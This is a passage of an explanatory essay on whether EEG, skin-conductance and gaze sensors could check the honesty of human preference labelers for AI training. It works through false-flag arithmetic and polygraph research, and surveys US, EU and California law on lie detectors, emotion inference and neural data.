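Lowering the weight reduces the influence of sincere and fake reactions by the same proportion. The lower weight therefore stops the flat owner from making B win, but it also stops an honest resident who has a good reason to prefer B.

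Harada and Oseki's decoder seems to be closer to the first case, since most of its accuracy came from the text. That doesn't show how far a skilled faker could shift its scores. To find out, researchers would need to test the calibrated decoder on new recordings from people trying to mislead it.

The readers in that experiment also didn't decide what counted as better, because the researchers took this from existing labels. The more a decoder relies on such labels, the less a reader can steer it, but the more influence the people who supplied the labels have. A decoder that uses no signal from the reader is an ordinary AI judge, and Harada and Oseki call the output of their text-only decoder "AI feedback".

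Relying on the text also protects least on close questions, where an organiser most needs people's judgments. If $t$ is only 0.05, even a weight of 0.1 allows scores from about −0.06 to 0.15, so a single labeler's reaction can decide the winner.

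## Can physiological readings be used to check ordinary labels?

An organiser could train on labelers' clicks and use bodily or brain signals only to decide which clicks to review. Labelers would compare answers as usual while wearing a sensor. If someone clicked on B but the decoder estimated that they preferred A, the organiser would investigate, for example by asking more people about the same pair. The decoder could be less accurate than if it replaced the clicks, because a wrong reading would lead to a review rather than corrupt the data. But if steerers are rare, most of the people flagged will be honest. All labelers would also have a reason to distort the readings if their pay or jobs depended on them, and United States and European Union law forbids many versions of this check for employed labelers.

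### What a mismatch can mean

The check is meant to catch a flat owner who likes answer A and finds it fairer, but clicks on B. It works much less well on an owner who dislikes A because restrictions would cost them money. In all four cases below, the owner believes that A is fairer.

| Owner's reaction favors | Owner clicks on | Honest? | Mismatch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Yes | No |
| A | B | No | Yes |
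| B | A | Yes | Yes |
| B | B | No | No |

If owners' feelings follow their interests, the check flags those who put their interests aside and passes those who lie.

Labelers may also dislike content that is correct. For example, a labeler could wince at an accurate medical answer that describes an infected wound in unpleasant detail, and still rightly prefer it to a pleasant answer with the wrong dose.

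Some physiological reactions have nothing to do with preference. A resident who sees their own street mentioned in answer B might react strongly without liking the answer. Being tested can also cause a reaction. The National Research Council cites evidence that truthful people may respond as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty. An honest labeler who knows the organiser suspects them could therefore be more likely to fail the next check.

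Decoding errors also produce mismatches. If a decoder reads reactions correctly 80% of the time, one honest click in five will look like a mismatch. A single mismatch is therefore weak evidence against a labeler, and the organiser has to count how many each labeler has.

### How many flags would be right?

Suppose each labeler judges 200 pairs, and a steerer lies about 20 of them. With the same decoder, an honest labeler will average 40 mismatches and the steerer will average 52, with 36 from honest clicks and 16 from lies. If the decoder's errors are independent and the organiser flags everyone with at least 48 mismatches, the check will catch about 80% of steerers and wrongly flag about 10% of honest labelers.

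On a panel of 1,000 with 20 steerers, this gives the first row of the table. The second row assumes that countermeasures cut detection to 33%, as they did in *Lying in the Scanner*. That test used a different task, so the 33% figure is only an illustration.

| | Steerers flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasures | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 14% |
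| With countermeasures | About 7 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 6% |

Most of the flags are wrong because honest labelers outnumber steerers by 49 to 1. Nobody knows the real share of steerers, but if it were 200 of the 1,000 labelers, about two thirds of the flags would be correct without countermeasures.

The National Research Council worked through a similar example with 10 spies among 10,000 government employees. It assumed a test more accurate than it thought the polygraph could be. With a threshold that caught 8 of the spies, the test would also flag 1,598 loyal employees, so only about 1 in 200 of the people flagged would be a spy. A threshold that flagged fewer people would reduce the false alarms to 39 but miss 8 of the 10 spies. The labeling example looks better mainly because it assumes steerers are 20 times as common as spies.

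The check can still save reviewers work, even though most of the labelers it flags are not steerers. The 114 flagged labelers would include 16 steerers, compared with about two among 114 labelers chosen at random. Even if steerers used countermeasures, the flagged group would contain about three times as many of them as a random group of the same size.

This helps only if the review can establish who lied. Doctors sometimes screen patients with an imperfect test because they have a better one for those who test positive. The National Research Council says the polygraph has no such follow-up test, and advises agencies that use it for screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. An organiser can check factual labels against trusted answers, but has no similar way to check a label on which answer about holiday lets is fairer.

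### People who are hard to read

The 10% error rate also depends on the decoder working equally well on everyone. Kim and colleagues' decoder was between 70% and 90% accurate for most people. If it read an honest labeler's reactions correctly only 70% of the time, that labeler would average 60 mismatches, and the same threshold of 48 would flag them about 97% of the time. If it read a steerer's reactions correctly 90% of the time, the steerer would average 36 mismatches and almost always pass.

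The organiser could set a separate threshold for each person, based on how often their readings match their clicks on uncontroversial questions. But a steerer could then react inconsistently to those questions on purpose, to seem hard to read and get a more lenient threshold.

Counting mismatches by subject would handle decoding errors better. If all 20 of a steerer's lies concern holiday lets, the steerer will average 16 mismatches on those 20 pairs, while an honest labeler will average 4. Flagging everyone with 10 or more would catch nearly every steerer who used no countermeasures and wrongly flag only two or three of the 980 honest labelers.

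However, this doesn't solve the problem of mixed feelings, because honest owners who dislike A but keep choosing it would have as many mismatches on this subject as the liars. The organiser would also have to guess which subjects labelers would try to steer, and a steerer would need to fake only 20 reactions to avoid detection.

### What happens when pay depends on the reading

Honest labelers have no reason to distort the readings if the readings have no consequences for them, but they do if they can lose their job over a flag. Suppose the job is worth $2,000 to an honest labeler. A 10% risk of a false flag costs them $200 on average, so they have good reason to try to lower that risk. If the organiser ran the check every month and its errors were independent, it would flag about 72% of honest labelers at least once in a year.

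Some honest labelers would try countermeasures, as nearly half of the innocent participants did for a $1 bonus in the 2001 polygraph experiment. The organiser could then no longer treat signs of a countermeasure as evidence of steering.

Labelers can avoid a mismatch more easily by changing their label. An honest owner who dislikes A but finds it fairer could protect their job by choosing B. Their label would then match their reaction but be false. A penalty for mismatches therefore pushes people to report their first reaction even when the organiser has asked for a considered judgment, and could create the kind of bias it was supposed to remove.

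The best argument for penalties is deterrence. The National Research Council thinks polygraph screening probably discourages some wrongdoing and prompts some confessions, because people believe it works. Labelers who wear a sensor every day have more chances to learn how well it works than someone who takes one test. The council also warns that too much faith in a test can lead an organisation to relax its other precautions, and that skilled people may leave because of a false alarm or the fear of one. A labeling company could lose medical experts this way, and a panel meant to represent the public would lose people who object to monitoring or whose reactions are hard to read.

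A milder design would review labels rather than people. The organiser would send mismatched pairs to additional labelers and keep the readings from anyone who decides on pay. Honest labelers would then have nothing to fear from a mismatch, though a steerer would still want to avoid one. But organisers can already choose pairs for extra review without sensors, for instance by picking those on which labelers disagree. The sensors would be worth their cost only if they found false labels that this method missed, and nobody appears to have compared the two.

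### US law on lie detectors

The U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* bars most private employers from requiring or suggesting a lie detector test, using the results of one, or punishing anyone who refuses. Workers can't sign these rights away in a contract.

The law defines a lie detector mainly by its purpose. The term includes the polygraph and any "similar device" used to form an opinion about whether a person is honest. An EEG headset or a skin sensor would probably count if the organiser used it to look for dishonest labelers, but might not if the organiser used it only to estimate which answer people liked.

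Employers may request a polygraph test while investigating a specific loss, such as theft or sabotage, if the worker had access to the property and the employer has reasonable grounds to suspect them. This doesn't cover routine checks. The instrument must record at least heart and circulatory activity, breathing and skin conductance, so a test based only on brain activity or gaze wouldn't qualify. The examiner can't ask about political beliefs, and the employer can't dismiss someone because of the chart alone. Separate exceptions cover governments, some security firms and companies that handle controlled drugs.

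A fake sensor isn't a legal way to deter steering either. Federal regulations (eCFR) prohibit employers from pretending to use a polygraph. The law protects employees and job applicants, so whether freelance labelers are protected depends on whether they legally count as employees.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The EU left the ban unchanged when it amended the law in July 2026 (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*).

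The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret the ban broadly. They aren't binding, but they address several points that matter for labeling:

- The ban covers inferences from biometric data, which include EEG, heartbeat and eye tracking. The list doesn't mention skin conductance, but the legal definition covers physiological characteristics in general.
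- Satisfaction and amusement count as emotions, and the ban also extends to intentions. A decoder that estimates whether a labeler is satisfied with an answer, as Zhang and colleagues' did, would probably fall under it.
- A workplace can be virtual, and contractors and self-employed people have the same protection as employees.
- "Safety" means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. An organiser therefore couldn't justify the check as a defence against dishonest labels.

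The ban has no exception for workers who consent, but it doesn't cover some simpler uses of the same sensors. The European Commission gives the example of a school that uses gaze tracking to detect cheating in online exams without inferring students' emotions. By the same reasoning, an organiser could check whether a labeler had looked at both answers before clicking. The law also exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, so universities could still test whether mismatch checks work.

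A separate European Union law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), protects people who find work through digital platforms, as many labelers do. From December 2026, it bars these platforms from using automated monitoring to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, and from using personal data to infer political opinions. The second ban could rule out a decoder that estimates which side of a political question a labeler favors.

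### State laws on neural data

California also passed a workplace law on September 30, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer workers' emotional states or to collect neural data, meaning measurements of activity in the central or peripheral nervous system. An employer couldn't use such a tool to record EEG, even without trying to infer emotions. Skin conductance may not count as neural data, but using the tool to infer from it that someone is excited or upset would still break the law. The law's definition of an employer includes companies that hire through a labor contractor, so it could cover an AI company that gets its labelers from a data vendor.

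AB 1883 makes exceptions for safety and for some defense and aviation work. Penalties are at most $500 per violation, but a panel of 1,000 could involve many violations. Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the year after the governor signs them, so this one would take effect on January 1, 2027.

The texts of the three employment laws suggest the following results for employed labelers, though courts might interpret them differently.

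| Use of the sensor | US polygraph law | EU AI Act | California's AB 1883 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG to judge honesty | Probably banned | Probably banned | Banned |
| EEG to estimate which answer a person likes | Possibly allowed | Probably banned | Banned |
| Skin conductance to estimate excitement | Possibly allowed | Probably banned | Banned |
| Gaze to check that a person looked at both answers | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

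Other state laws treat neural data as a matter of consumer privacy, and most of them allow collection with consent. Pluribus News's *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counts five states with such laws by mid-2026: Colorado, California, Connecticut, Montana and Vermont. They differ on which signals and people they cover:

- Connecticut's law covers only measurements of the central nervous system, as Spivack and Victory (2025), in *Neural Data State Tracker Chart*, explain. That includes EEG but not skin conductance.
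- Montana's law also covers the peripheral nervous system, but not information from what Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) calls "downstream physical indicators". Sweating, heart rate and pupil size probably fall into this excluded group. Collecting the data that the law does cover requires express consent.
- Colorado's law requires people to opt in but excludes employees, according to Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025). California's consumer privacy law includes employees but gives them only a limited right to opt out.

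These privacy laws matter most for chatbot users and volunteers, whom the employment laws generally don't protect. The EU ban doesn't cover ordinary users at home either, although the AI Act treats emotion recognition there as high-risk and sets extra requirements. An organiser could therefore check volunteers' readings more freely than employees', but a volunteer who plans to lie can refuse to wear the sensor. If the organiser turns away everyone who refuses, the panel also loses honest people who value their privacy.
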